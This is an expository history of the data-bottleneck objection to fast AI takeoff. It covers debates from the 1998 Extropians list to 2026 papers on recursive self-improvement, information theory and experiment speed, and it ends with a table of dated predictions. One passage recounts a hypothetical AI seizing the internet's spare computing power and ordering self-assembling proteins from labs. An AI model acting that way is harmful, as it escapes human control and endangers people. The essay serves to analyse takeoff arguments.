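# The data-bottleneck objection to fast AI takeoff, from the 2000s to 2026

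## What does the data-bottleneck objection say?

The data-bottleneck objection is an argument against the idea that artificial intelligence (AI) could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months. Its proponents argue that what a mind can know or do depends on the data it gets from its environment, so faster thinking alone soon stops helping. They have raised the objection since the 2000s, first on mailing lists and blogs and later in research papers. In 2026 it is part of an ongoing dispute about AI systems that do AI research.

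### Fast takeoff and the intelligence explosion

Fast takeoff means a rise from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI within months or less. The best-known argument for it comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. He thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He expected the first such machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", but declined to guess how later ones would work, since machines would design them.

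The term intelligence explosion now covers any feedback loop in which AI improves AI and each improvement helps bring the next one sooner. In recursive self-improvement, a system improves its own ability to improve itself or to build its successors. The AI company Anthropic uses the term for the complete case, in which a system designs and develops its successor with no human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states, "We are not there yet". By May 2026, though, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged. A software intelligence explosion runs on better algorithms and training methods while computing hardware stays roughly fixed. It could in principle go quickly, because it doesn't require new chip factories between rounds of improvement.

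Good's argument doesn't specify how much each machine improves on the last. A machine might design a slightly better one, which then manages a smaller improvement, and so on until progress stops. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, compares self-improvement to the chain reaction in the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to k new ones. Such a reaction dies away if k is below one and grows until someone stops it if k is above one. He calls self-improvement with returns below one an "intelligence fizzle". Returns slightly above one would give "combustion", a gradual acceleration of ordinary economic growth, and returns well above one would give an intelligence explosion.

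The time each round takes also matters. In the Chicago pile, k was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of fission products. If the prompt neutrons alone had given the same k, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky, who defends fast takeoff, offers the pile as a simple starting case, not as evidence about AI, but it also helps sort the critics' claims. A critic may think that a lack of data pushes k below one, or may grant that AI can improve itself indefinitely but argue that each round has to wait for data from outside, much as the late neutrons slowed the pile.

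### The objection, and a detective without clues

An AI can draw conclusions from evidence by thinking, but it cannot get evidence that nobody has collected that way. However fast it thinks, it will eventually have drawn the conclusions its data can support, and after that it can improve only as fast as new data arrive.

According to the data-bottleneck objection, a more intelligent system can learn more from the same data, perhaps far more, but it cannot decide between two explanations that fit the data equally well just by thinking longer. For example, if a case file fits two suspects equally well, even a brilliant detective cannot work out from the file which of them did it, though one fingerprint might settle the question. Defenders of fast takeoff can accept all of this. They disagree with proponents of the objection about how much can be learned from existing data and how long it would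 take to collect the missing evidence.

Critics have given at least three different reasons for the objection, and people often run them together. They lead one to expect different things.

### The information-theory version

On the information-theory version, a closed system cannot gain knowledge or intelligence without outside input. The formal result behind it is the data-processing inequality. Let X be some fact about the world, Y the data a system holds about it, and Z whatever the system works out from Y. If Z depends on X only by way of Y, then

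I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For the detective, X is the murderer's identity, Y is the file and Z is her report. The report cannot carry more information about the murderer than the file did.

The theorem is standard, but its bearing on AI is much harder to settle. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, consider a language model whose successor learns only to reproduce the original's output. The successor is a copy if the training works perfectly; otherwise it drifts from the original, and nothing ensures that the drift is an improvement. They conclude that self-improvement needs some check other than agreement with the model's own output, such as an experiment or a program that verifies proofs.

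They also withdraw the stronger claim that outside data must keep some minimum share in every generation. In their simple model, a step with a share α of outside data multiplies the remaining error by 1 − α. If the shares fall as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the error after t steps is 1/(t + 1) of its original size, so it goes to zero even though the share of outside data does too. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) still give the result in something like its older form, saying that a system needs "an unvanishing stream of external signal" unless it can build and test explicit models of its own.

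The larger gap between the theorem and the objection is that the inequality limits what the data contain, while a finite mind may be nowhere near that limit. The rules of arithmetic already determine whether a given hundred-digit number is prime, but someone still has to do the calculation to find out, and by doing it they learn something in the ordinary sense of the word. Zenil and colleagues accept that the inequality sets a ceiling and that different search methods can reach different parts of the same information.

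Schaul, a researcher at Google DeepMind, goes much further in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024). He argues that an agent in a closed system can master any desired capability if its feedback is informative enough and aligned with the goal, its experience is broad enough, and it has enough capacity and resources. This is a position paper and includes no experiments.

If the information-theory version of the objection holds for AI, a system sealed off from outside input should level off or get worse on tests it did not write, however much computing it uses. Testing this prediction requires deciding what counts as outside input. A program that learns chess by playing itself sees no human games, but it is given the rules, which determine who won. Its improvement would contradict the prediction only if the rules are not considered outside input.

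### The experiment version

According to the experiment version of the objection, discoveries need observations and experiments that take time in the world, however fast a mind thinks. Kevin Kelly, an early proponent, called the belief that thinking alone is enough "thinkism" in *Thinkism* (The Technium, 2008).

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts a moderate form of this objection, even though he expects AI that works like a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies running at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. *Machines of Loving Grace* lists several limits on what such AI could do. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too little accelerator data to choose between them, and Amodei is not sure that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Growing cells can take days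 or weeks, animal experiments can take months, and experiments on people often take years.

Suppose a project spends a share w of its time waiting for results, and the experiments stay the same. Then even infinitely fast thought can speed up the project by a factor of at most 1/w. A project that spends half its time waiting can at most double its pace, and one that spends a tenth of its time waiting can go at most ten times as fast.

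That calculation is weak because it assumes that the experiments stay the same. Amodei thinks that many of the most important discoveries in biology don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them in parallel, and that smarter researchers could invent ways to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals. He guesses that researchers could discover major new tools in biology at least ten times faster. He finds it implausible that real-world data limit progress so much that better-than-human intelligence would add very little.

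If the experiment version of the objection is right, progress should be fast where a trial takes seconds, as in much of software, and slow where a trial takes months. Slow progress in medicine would not be enough to confirm this, because regulation and paperwork cause some of the delay in clinical trials. The comparison has to isolate the delay caused by the natural processes being studied.

### The training-data version

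The third reason, in the training-data version of the objection, is that present AI systems need large stocks of suitable examples to learn from, and these run out or are slow to produce.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that developers make these systems by deep learning, in which a model learns from examples rather than following hand-written instructions, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections when it makes mistakes. A language model reads and predicts text in tokens, units that are usually a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, it learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text. The usual measure of its error on one token is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The error is one bit if p is 1/2 and four bits if p is 1/16, and training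 lowers the average error. An epoch is one complete pass over the dataset. Researchers use fitted formulas called scaling laws to predict a model's error from its size and the amount of data.

Later stages of training include reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns by trial and reward. The reward can be automatic when a program can check the answers, for example by running the model's code against tests. The model practises in an RL environment, which is a set of tasks with an automatic or rubric-based scorer. Developers also use synthetic data, which a model or program produces, in place of data recorded from people or the world. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a shift since January 2025 in where gains come from. Earlier gains came largely from using bigger models, more data and more computing power in initial training, while recent gains have come increasingly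 from later training and from extra computing when the model is used. So "running out of data" can now mean a shortage of good tasks and scorers as well as a shortage of text.

How much this matters depends on sample efficiency, which is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Present systems "need much more data than a human to learn a new skill", according to *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. A better algorithm may learn enough from a set of examples that is far too small for another, but no algorithm can get around the data-processing inequality.

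If the training-data version is right, progress should slow as good examples run out, and it should slow first in skills that few people have recorded. The price of each useful example should also rise.

### Quantity, quality and coverage

Data can be short in more than one way. Forethought uses a breakdown that it credits to Herbie Bradley:

- Quantity: the developer needs more of what it already has, for instance more Wikipedia text, or more coding tasks at the same level of difficulty.
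- Quality: the data teach the right skills at too low a level. Step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems, written by experts, would help, and so would throwing out bad pages.
- Coverage: the data leave out some knowledge or skill altogether. A model may have seen thousands of finished financial spreadsheets and no record of anyone building one, or it may have nothing on how to operate the machines in a factory.

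Fixing one kind of data shortage may not help with another, and can make it worse. Doubling the number of encyclopedia articles would not teach a model to run a lathe, and strict filtering raises the quality of the data but leaves less of it. Forethought applies this distinction between kinds of shortage to AI systems that do AI research, and concludes that shortages would slow them but not stop progress from accelerating.

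### What counts as a prediction

Both sides have made forecasts, but a forecast is worth checking only if it has a date and is clear enough to be proved wrong. One of Good's forecasts meets both conditions. In a passage that appears in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, he judged it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. No one did, so the forecast failed, though his wording allowed for that possibility. His separate argument that such a machine would set off an explosion has no date and cannot be tested directly until the machine exists. Yudkowsky proposed that each side state its assumptions about returns precisely enough to show which ones the historical record rules out.

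"Slower than otherwise" is also a different claim from "impossible". One clear counterexample refutes a claim of impossibility, but testing whether something is slower than otherwise requires a comparison with a case that often never happened. Forethought judges that AI progress in 2025 was slower than it would have been with more good internet text, but that new techniques such as RL kept up the overall pace. A chart of steady progress neither confirms nor refutes the first part of that judgement. Training the same model on different amounts of data provides a better test, at least for that model.

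The size of the slowdown also matters, because a fast takeoff is one that happens within months. If a data shortage stretched a takeoff from three months to six, the takeoff would still be fast. Critics could say the shortage had prevented a fast takeoff only if it stretched those three months about fortyfold, to ten years.

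## Who raised the objection before 2018, and what did each side predict?

### Experiments and senses on the Extropians list

The dispute over data began among people who already expected machines to become more intelligent than humans. Many of them wrote to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of life extension, nanotechnology and AI, and called the upheaval they expected the Singularity. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, had popularised the word in a 1993 essay, where he predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence.

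Vinge expected the change to be fast because machines would simulate possibilities faster than people do. People already solve problems far faster than evolution because they can run through many possibilities in their heads, while natural selection tests each design through the survival of real organisms. The speedup is limited to problems where a simulation can replace a real trial.

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, and two weeks of open debate on the list followed that September, according to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. One of the thirteen, Max More, a philosopher and a founder of the Extropian movement, gave an early and clear statement of the experiment version of the objection. He granted that a computer might run a human-level mind very fast, but wrote that it would still have to "conduct experiments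 and await their results" and work with slower people and organisations. Millions of such minds might bring impressively swift improvements, but he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", and thought that enormous gains in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries. Vinge's published response didn't address the point about experiments. He still thought the transition would be very fast, though he hoped for a slow one because it would be safer.

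Alexander Chislenko, another of the thirteen, raised a related problem with programs that evolve their own designs. Such programs have to test their designs, which is slow for a spacecraft and dangerous for a nuclear power plant. He warned that if researchers could model an insect and then got a million times more speed and memory, but no better design methods, they would have only "a lot of very fast insects".

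That July, Damien Sullivan had remarked on the list that insects' tiny sensors and tiny brains together give them rather limited perceptions. Leitl (1998), in *Re: The Singularity*, replied that human senses are limited too, and that people already extend their senses and minds with tools.

Eugene Leitl returned to the subject in 2002 in an exchange with Robert Bradbury, which contains a different answer to the experiment version of the objection, namely to collect the data faster. Bradbury wrote that until 2000, biologists had found most protein interactions with fairly primitive laboratory experiments. Then the company Cellzome used robots to do this work, and by early 2002 it had covered a third of the proteins in yeast. In *Re: Singularity and AIs*, Leitl (2002) thought that a similar automated line might measure the structures of small proteins within hours, which would remove the immediate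 need to compute how they fold.

But neither man thought data was the main constraint. Bradbury worried that an AI that could change only its own software could improve only so far until people built it better hardware. He expected small groups to have computing power equal to a human mind by 2010–2015, which Leitl called far too optimistic. Leitl's first bottleneck was the speed at which processors could reach memory. In a second post (Leitl 2002), he added the control loop between sensors and moving parts, which he thought had to respond within about 20 milliseconds.

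In *Re: AI over the Internet* (2001), Yudkowsky instead named software as the likely constraint, and he expected the last stages to go quickly. He thought an AI that could take off using the whole internet's computing power would need only another month or two before it could do so on the fastest supercomputer, and a month or two more before it could do so on whatever machine its makers had used. He gave no measurements for these intervals. The fullest discussion of the information-theory version of the objection was in Matt Mahoney's threads on another mailing list, SL4.

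### Many small insights or a few deep ones

Hanson's objection to fast takeoff was about knowledge more than experiments. In September 1998, he argued on the Extropians list that people have been making themselves more capable for a hundred thousand years, mostly by accumulating small improvements. He said they make the big, easy improvements early, so later ones are harder to find, and that whole economies improve together. He saw no reason why an isolated AI should find a long run of easy improvements. He had drawn the same lesson from AI research, where progress seemed to need many small insights that take years of study to build up. John Clark, another member of the list, asked what would happen if the rate of small insights rose astronomically. Hanson answered that somebody would first have to explain why it should.

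Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, rejected the comparison with human history because evolution had improved people from outside, whereas an AI would improve itself. He expected sharp jumps separated by bottlenecks, since each gain in intelligence either would or would not make the system efficient enough to find the next. He thought the history of AI already looked like this, with a few big wins "in a vast wasteland of useless failures". He admitted he was guessing where the first bottleneck would fall. Elsewhere in the same discussion, he wrote that with a human brain's computing power and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he thought he could build an AI with superhuman scientific ability within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

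Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, argued that past trends in economic growth would lead to a much faster mode of growth in about a century and a half. In his view, a new technology could bring it sooner only by greatly raising the return on investment.

Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed the argument in late 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias, in posts that they and colleagues later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson began with an imaginary company that makes tools for improving its own tools, and asked why it should outgrow the rest of the economy. His historical example was Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer who tried to make his team more productive with better computer tools. The team invented a good deal, but other people used the inventions too, and the team gained no runaway advantage. Yudkowsky's main evidence was human evolution.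 Human brains have the same general plan as chimpanzee brains and are only a few times larger, yet humans have gone to the Moon. He concluded that a modest change in design can produce an enormous change in ability. *Why AI may not foom* notes that he also repeatedly brought up nuclear chain reactions.

Yudkowsky and Hanson both drew on the work of the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. Yudkowsky counted Lenat's program Eurisko, which looked for new rules of thumb and could alter its own, among the field's few big successes. Eurisko eventually ran out of useful discoveries, and Lenat concluded that it lacked ordinary knowledge of the world. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to enter that knowledge by hand. Hanson praised Cyc in 2008 because he thought that a mind's content mattered more than its architecture. J. Storrs Hall wrote in 2007 that AI researchers called the hope of unlimited self-improvement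 the "bootstrap fallacy", because decades of self-improving programs had stalled at a disappointingly low level. Hall accepted that record but did not think it settled what a more general learner could do.

The argument about insights bears on the argument about data. If ability comes mostly from content, a new AI has to gather that content or copy it from somebody, and a small project cannot easily get far ahead of the rest of the world. A well-designed mind can fill in the content for itself if ability comes mostly from design. One test would be to give the same design different amounts of knowledge, and different designs the same knowledge. In 2008 nobody had a learner general enough for this test, and both men argued from analogies.

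### "Thinkism" and its critics

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, published his essay on thinkism in The Technium in late 2008. He imagined that a smarter-than-human AI appears on 12 February 2045, the 97th birthday of the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, and predicted that "not much" would happen the next day. He was replying to a scenario in which such an AI takes over the internet's spare computing power in hours and works out how to design artificial proteins in a few hours more. It then emails orders to laboratories, and two days later a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a device for building nanotechnology. The scenario leaves no time for failed attempts, so the proteins have to work the first time.

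Kelly argued that nobody can learn how a cell ages or how to cure cancer just by reading the existing literature and thinking about it. He also argued that an AI could not produce working fusion in a day by thinking about every past nuclear experiment, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He thought simulations would help, but researchers would have to test them against real cells, and those tests would take as long as the cells' own processes take.

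The collider example supports Kelly's objection more clearly than the ageing example does. Data at a collider's energies don't exist until it has run, and intelligence cannot replace them. On ageing, biologists had already published far more than any one person could read, and nobody in 2008 knew how much a better reader could learn from it. Kelly asserted that the existing research would not be enough, but he conceded that AI could significantly speed up science and would ask questions no human would ask. His argument is strong against the prospect of discoveries in a day but much weaker against discoveries in a few years. He nevertheless told his readers that they need not worry about the Singularity in their lifetimes.

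*Think Twice* (2013), a long reply, splits the disagreement into two questions: how much data a mind needs to reach a conclusion, and whether experiments can run faster than people are used to. On the first question, it cites inventions that people could have made much earlier, where they lacked ideas rather than evidence. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials for hot-air balloons, but the first recorded flight came in 1783. Around 100 BC, Greek craftsmen made the Antikythera mechanism, which had about 30 interlocking bronze gears, and nobody made anything as complex for more than 1,400 years.

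The reply also cites a study in which half the participants recognised Napoleon from a picture of six by seven pixels, about 168 bits of information. But they could do so only because they had seen him before, and they would have learned very little from a picture of a stranger that size. The example shows only that a mind can use very little evidence to choose among possibilities it already knows. Yudkowsky had made a more extreme version of the reply's argument in his 2008 story *That Alien Message*.

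*Think Twice* proposes running experiments faster, in parallel and on a smaller scale, and choosing them better. A more intelligent researcher might learn from ten experiments what another learns from a thousand. One robotic system already tested 1,536 compounds at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. But such a machine runs more tests at once without shortening any of them. If cells take a week to respond, all 1,536 results arrive after a week, and a second round that depends on them takes another week. The reply itself uses the figure of a mind running at ten million times human speed, and to such a mind a one-day experiment would seem to last about 27,000 years.

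The reply's best evidence that effort speeds up science is the Second World War, which it credits with radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers within six years. Its guess is that innovation went three to four times as fast as before the war. The list overstates what the war produced, since radar stations were working and a jet had flown before it began. Even if the guess is right, a fourfold gain from wartime spending is far smaller than the speedup the reply suggests for a superintelligence, "microseconds rather than months".

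Some defenders of fast takeoff made more limited claims. According to *New report*, Yudkowsky's 2013 paper on returns to intelligence asks whether the need to sense and manipulate the world would slow faster thinkers, and by how much. Much later, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, granted that thinking a thousand times faster wouldn't necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster, since some of the work isn't thinking.

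### How close are we to the limits of observation?

By 2010 the argument had shifted from whether AI needs data to whether data already limits progress. In October of that year the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg pointed out on his blog that computing hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 and the number of computer scientists had grown twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. He suspected a serial bottleneck. Researchers have to design an experiment, run it and see the result before planning the next, so 10,000 people working for one year probably cannot match 1,000 people working for ten.

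Commenters on the forum LessWrong discussed the same issue soon afterwards. A contributor writing as rwallace had argued that capability follows a steady curve, and that speeding up one part of a system only exposes a bottleneck somewhere else. He thought one such bottleneck would always remain, because all information ultimately comes from "feedback from the real world". Another commenter objected that an AI could far surpass people before it reached this limit, because people make observations much more slowly than physics allows and don't draw every conclusion they could from the observations they have.

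rwallace replied that AI developers were already up against the data limit. If they could get better results by using less data and more computation, they would be doing so. Better algorithms and more computing power would reduce the data needed for a given level of performance, but only as fast as the curve had always moved. The first part of this reply is sound economics. A sensible developer spends on data and on computation until an extra dollar buys the same improvement from either, so both are scarce at once. But it doesn't follow that the need for data will go on falling at the old pace. People had set that pace, and the dispute was about what would happen once AI systems did the research.

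Nick Szabo, a computer scientist and legal scholar, made a more technical argument in January 2011. He had worked with evolutionary algorithms, which generate many candidate designs, score them, and breed new candidates from the best. The score usually comes from a simulation, so the program learns about the real world only as far as the simulation is accurate. A program could rediscover Kepler's laws of planetary motion from orbital data in seconds. But according to Szabo, after about 20 years of work on evolving programs, the computer scientist John Koza had produced only about 20 useful inventions, mostly in electronic circuits, which are easy to simulate. Szabo added that evolving a better evolutionary program was useless in practice, because the only way to score a candidate was to run it.

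From this Szabo concluded that there would be no runaway. Progress would be incremental, with much larger gains in "simulable arenas" than elsewhere, and specialised programs would soundly beat any general intelligence in the marketplace. He also thought that feeding computers more text would not help much, because almost all human knowledge, including Wikipedia, was "nearly meaningless" to them. In 2014, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* took a very different view of such stores of text. Szabo could be wrong about text and still right about simulation, since a program might learn a great deal from text but struggle wherever it has no accurate simulator to practise in.

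In the comments under Szabo's post, a critic brought up a $20,000 bet on a similar question. The software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor had bet Kurzweil in 2002 that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In that test, judges hold typed conversations and try to tell the computer from a person. Kurzweil expected machines to acquire much of what they needed from scanned books. Kapor objected that people learn mainly through experience, and that book learning builds on that experience. His bet is one of the few early versions of the data objection with a deadline and agreed rules.

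### Scarce scientists or slow nature?

In early 2011 Sandberg asked the Extropians' successor list what would most limit how fast intelligence can amplify itself. He offered seven candidates, including gathering empirical information by experiment. Loosemore and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel answered them one by one in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011). They started from an AI that could understand its own design and asked whether anything would stop it from becoming 100 to 1,000 times as capable as a person.

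They conceded that some experiments might be impossible to speed up with any amount of intelligence, just as nine women cannot produce a baby in one month, but argued that nobody could say in advance which ones. For example, an AI waiting for a silicon crystal to grow might find a tiny experiment that gives the same information sooner.

Research laboratories want more good scientists than they can find or afford. Loosemore and Goertzel's main argument was that it would be an odd coincidence if those laboratories were also running experiments as fast as nature allows, since the two limits have little to do with each other. Companies complain that researchers are expensive, but "they do not complain that nature is just too slow". Loosemore and Goertzel argued that doubling the number of scientists would surely produce some who found faster methods.

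This is a good argument against the claim that experiments are already as fast as they can be. But the experiment version of the objection requires only that some experiments remain slow after clever people have improved them, and particle physicists waiting for a new collider do complain about this. How much faster experiments could get is a separate question, and Loosemore and Goertzel wrote that they had no solid basis for saying where the limits lie.

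Two other steps in their case depend on the answer. They argued that an AI that failed to improve its own software could build faster hardware instead, but they expected experiments on hardware to be slow. They also suggested that an AI at 1,000 times the human level might bring a thousand years of science and technology in one year, provided that physical experiments did not become a significant factor. Because they counted a climb lasting a century as "an explosion of sorts", their conclusion could be right even if a fast takeoff never happened.

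### Chollet and Yudkowsky, 2017

François Chollet, the engineer who created the deep learning library Keras, centred his essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) on the environment. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), by Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes the essay at length and answers it almost line by line. Sebastian Benthall made a more formal argument the same year about how data limits prediction.

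Chollet argued that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing, a culture and a set of problems to solve. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for more than a few days. Children who grow up without human company don't develop human intelligence, and a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have had few cognitive challenges to learn from. Improving the brain alone would therefore do little, just as speeding up one conveyor belt does little for a factory's output. He also thought science, which already improves its own tools, shows what self-improvement looks like in practice. He judged that physics made about as much progress from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950, and that medicine also progressed linearly.

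Yudkowsky agreed that a mind needs some experience of its surroundings, but denied that this shows it needs a lot. An AI might learn to control an octopus's body in three days rather than three decades. To show how a general learner copes with an unfamiliar world, he used a rule for predicting coin flips. After M heads and N tails, Laplace's rule of succession gives

P(heads on the next flip) = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

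Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 1/2 before any flips and 5/6 after four heads and no tails. If the coin actually lands heads 73% of the time, a predictor with 0.73 built in does best from the start, but Laplace's rule gets to roughly three quarters in about a dozen flips and close to 73% after a couple of hundred. If the coin lands heads only 7% of the time, the built-in predictor stays at 73% while Laplace's rule moves toward 7%. The general learner needs extra data because it assumes less about the coin, but not very much.

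A second example is more relevant to the data objection. Suppose the flips repeat the pattern heads, tails, tails. Laplace's rule settles on a one-third chance of heads and keeps losing about 0.92 bits per flip, however long the sequence gets. A person soon spots the pattern and then loses almost nothing. More data would never help Laplace's rule find the pattern, which a better learner can find from a short stretch of the same data. The example ignores how long data can take to collect. A couple of hundred flips take a few minutes, but a couple of hundred clinical trials run one after another would take centuries.

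Yudkowsky also cited AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that had just taught itself Go to a superhuman level in three days without any human games. He saw no sharp line between that and learning to reason or do science. He broadly accepted Chollet's picture of science in recent decades but blamed human institutions, which he did not expect to hold back a single unified AI.

Yudkowsky's guess about AI research is the most useful passage for comparing the two sides. Chollet had claimed that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagined researchers who think 1,000 times faster and have computers to work on, but can't run new physics or biology experiments. They would have to choose smaller computing experiments to avoid long waits, and he thought progress might be 50 times as fast rather than 1,000. If a project simply alternates between thinking and waiting,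 a 50-fold speedup means that just under 2% of its original time was spent waiting. Chollet's claim implies a far larger share, though neither man measured it.

### Predictions to check

Several forecasts from these exchanges have no date, including Szabo's claim that gains would be larger where simulators are good and Chollet's claim that progress would stay roughly linear. The predictions below have either a calendar date or a period that starts with a named event.

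| Source | Position | Prediction | When to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Expects fast takeoff | People have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence. | 2023 |
| Hanson, 1998 | Critic | If past trends hold, the world economy switches to a much faster mode of growth. | About 2150 |
| Yudkowsky, 1998 | Expects fast takeoff | A project on the Manhattan Project's scale, with computing power equal to a human brain, builds an AI with superhuman scientific ability. The Singularity follows within a year. | Five years after such a project starts, then one year more |
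| Yudkowsky, 2001 | Expects fast takeoff | An AI that can take off using the whole internet becomes able to do so on the fastest single supercomputer. | One to two months after it reaches the first stage |
| Bradbury, quoted by Leitl, 2002 | Expects hardware limits | Small groups have computing power equal to a human mind. | 2010–2015 |
| Kapor, 2002 | Critic | No computer has passed the Turing test under the rules of his bet with Kurzweil, who bet that one would. | 2029 |
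| Kelly in The Technium, 2008 | Critic | A smarter-than-human AI has "very possibly" emerged, more likely from Google than from Apple, IBM or a garage. | 2045 |
| Kelly in The Technium, 2008 | Critic | The arrival of a smarter-than-human AI brings no instant discoveries, such as a cure for ageing. | One year after it appears |

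## How much can a mind learn without new data?

Most early critics of fast takeoff argued from examples, such as particle colliders and growing cells. Matt Mahoney, a specialist in data compression, argued from mathematics. In June 2008 he asked the SL4 mailing list whether anyone had a model of recursive self-improvement, or RSI, by which he meant a simulation in which agents make themselves more intelligent without outside help. Mahoney (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*, gave four reasons for doubt:

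- A Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, cannot output a machine of greater "algorithmic complexity".
- An agent that could reliably build or test a more intelligent agent would already be that intelligent.
- Nobody knows how to test for an IQ above 200.
- Apart from evolution, he knew of no model of the process in people, animals, machines or software.

He also listed points on the other side. He estimated that a human brain can learn about 10⁹ bits of knowledge, while the genes that build it contain only about 10⁷ bits. He took this to mean that people have enough mental capacity to understand their own design.

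### Kolmogorov complexity and closed programs

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string of bits x, also called its algorithmic complexity, is the length of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. A million bits that alternate between 0 and 1 have very low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits, because no program can do much better than store the whole list. Changing the programming language changes K by no more than a fixed amount.

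Processing a string cannot add much to its complexity. For any computable function f,

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

where c is a constant. To see why, join the shortest program for x to the shortest program for f. Together they print f(x), so the shortest program for f(x) cannot be much longer than the pair.

A closed program receives no input and has no source of true randomness. Suppose such a program p runs for t steps. The instruction "run p for t steps" is enough to recreate the contents of its memory, so the complexity of those contents is at most the length of p, plus the bits needed to write t, plus a constant, however elaborate they look. Yudkowsky's example is a program that simulates 10⁴⁴ competing organisms, about as many as have ever lived on Earth, and prints the winner. The winner is no more complex, in this sense, than the code that sets up the tournament.

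The bits for t allow a small exception, which Peter de Blanc pointed out on SL4. A machine that copies itself and adds one to a model number stored in each copy has infinitely many different descendants. Only finitely many machines have a complexity of K or less, so at some point a machine must output one more complex than itself. But a number n takes only about log₂ n bits to write, so a trillion generations add only about 40 bits. Mahoney proved a similar limit later in 2008. According to Yampolskiy's *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* (2015), Mahoney showed that the complexity of the nth program in a self-improving series grows no faster than log n. Yampolskiy took this to mean that such a series could gain very little knowledge in practice.

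### What Mahoney left out, and how he would test for progress

Mahoney's definition of recursive self-improvement (RSI) was narrow. It excluded genetic algorithms, because an outsider chooses the test that decides which programs survive. That September, Mahoney also excluded machine learning, human education and economic development, writing that true RSI "does not make use of external information not available at the start". An AI that wrote the training code for its successor would not count if the successor then learned from new text. So even a proof that Mahoney's kind of RSI is impossible would not rule out most of the routes that defenders of fast takeoff have in mind.

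Mahoney's argument about testing, which doesn't depend on complexity, concerns how a system could recognise a successor more intelligent than itself. In a follow-up, he considered problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, such as factoring large numbers and proving theorems. He also imagined an agent that makes a randomly altered copy of itself and plays chess against it, with the loser dying. After many rounds the survivor should play very well, but he saw a limit, because the agents might eventually solve chess completely. Factoring ever larger numbers would avoid that limit. But nobody has proved that factoring is hard. People believe it is hard because many have failed at it, so an AI that succeeds has shown only that it is slightly more intelligent than they are.

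This objection is weaker than it looks. By 2017, AlphaGo Zero had surpassed every human Go player by playing against itself, so a system can sometimes surpass people through its own tests, at least where the rules decide who won. A list of problems that people have failed to solve is also existing data that an AI can work through. Zhang Jiaxin (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI make 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthroughs?"), reports that in May 2026 an AI disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős that had stood for 80 years. Mahoney's remaining worry was that a randomly altered copy is usually worse than its parent, and that the tests are too crude to make up for this. He had no measurements for this empirical claim.

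### Does more complexity mean more ability?

In November 2008 Yudkowsky answered the complexity argument in *Complexity and Intelligence*. He accepted that a closed system cannot raise its Kolmogorov complexity, but denied that it must do so to become more capable.

The version Yudkowsky attacked uses the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program will ever stop. No program can do this for every program, and one that could do it for all programs up to size N would need a complexity of about N or more. Critics inferred that a mind has to take in complexity from outside to solve harder problems. Yudkowsky called this a non-sequitur because it treats a necessary condition as a sufficient one. A mind could raise its complexity by "swallowing a bucket of random bits" and be no better at mathematics. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) similarly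 argues from Shannon's theory that random numbers can change how a system explores but give it no information about an outside quantity unless they correlate with that quantity.

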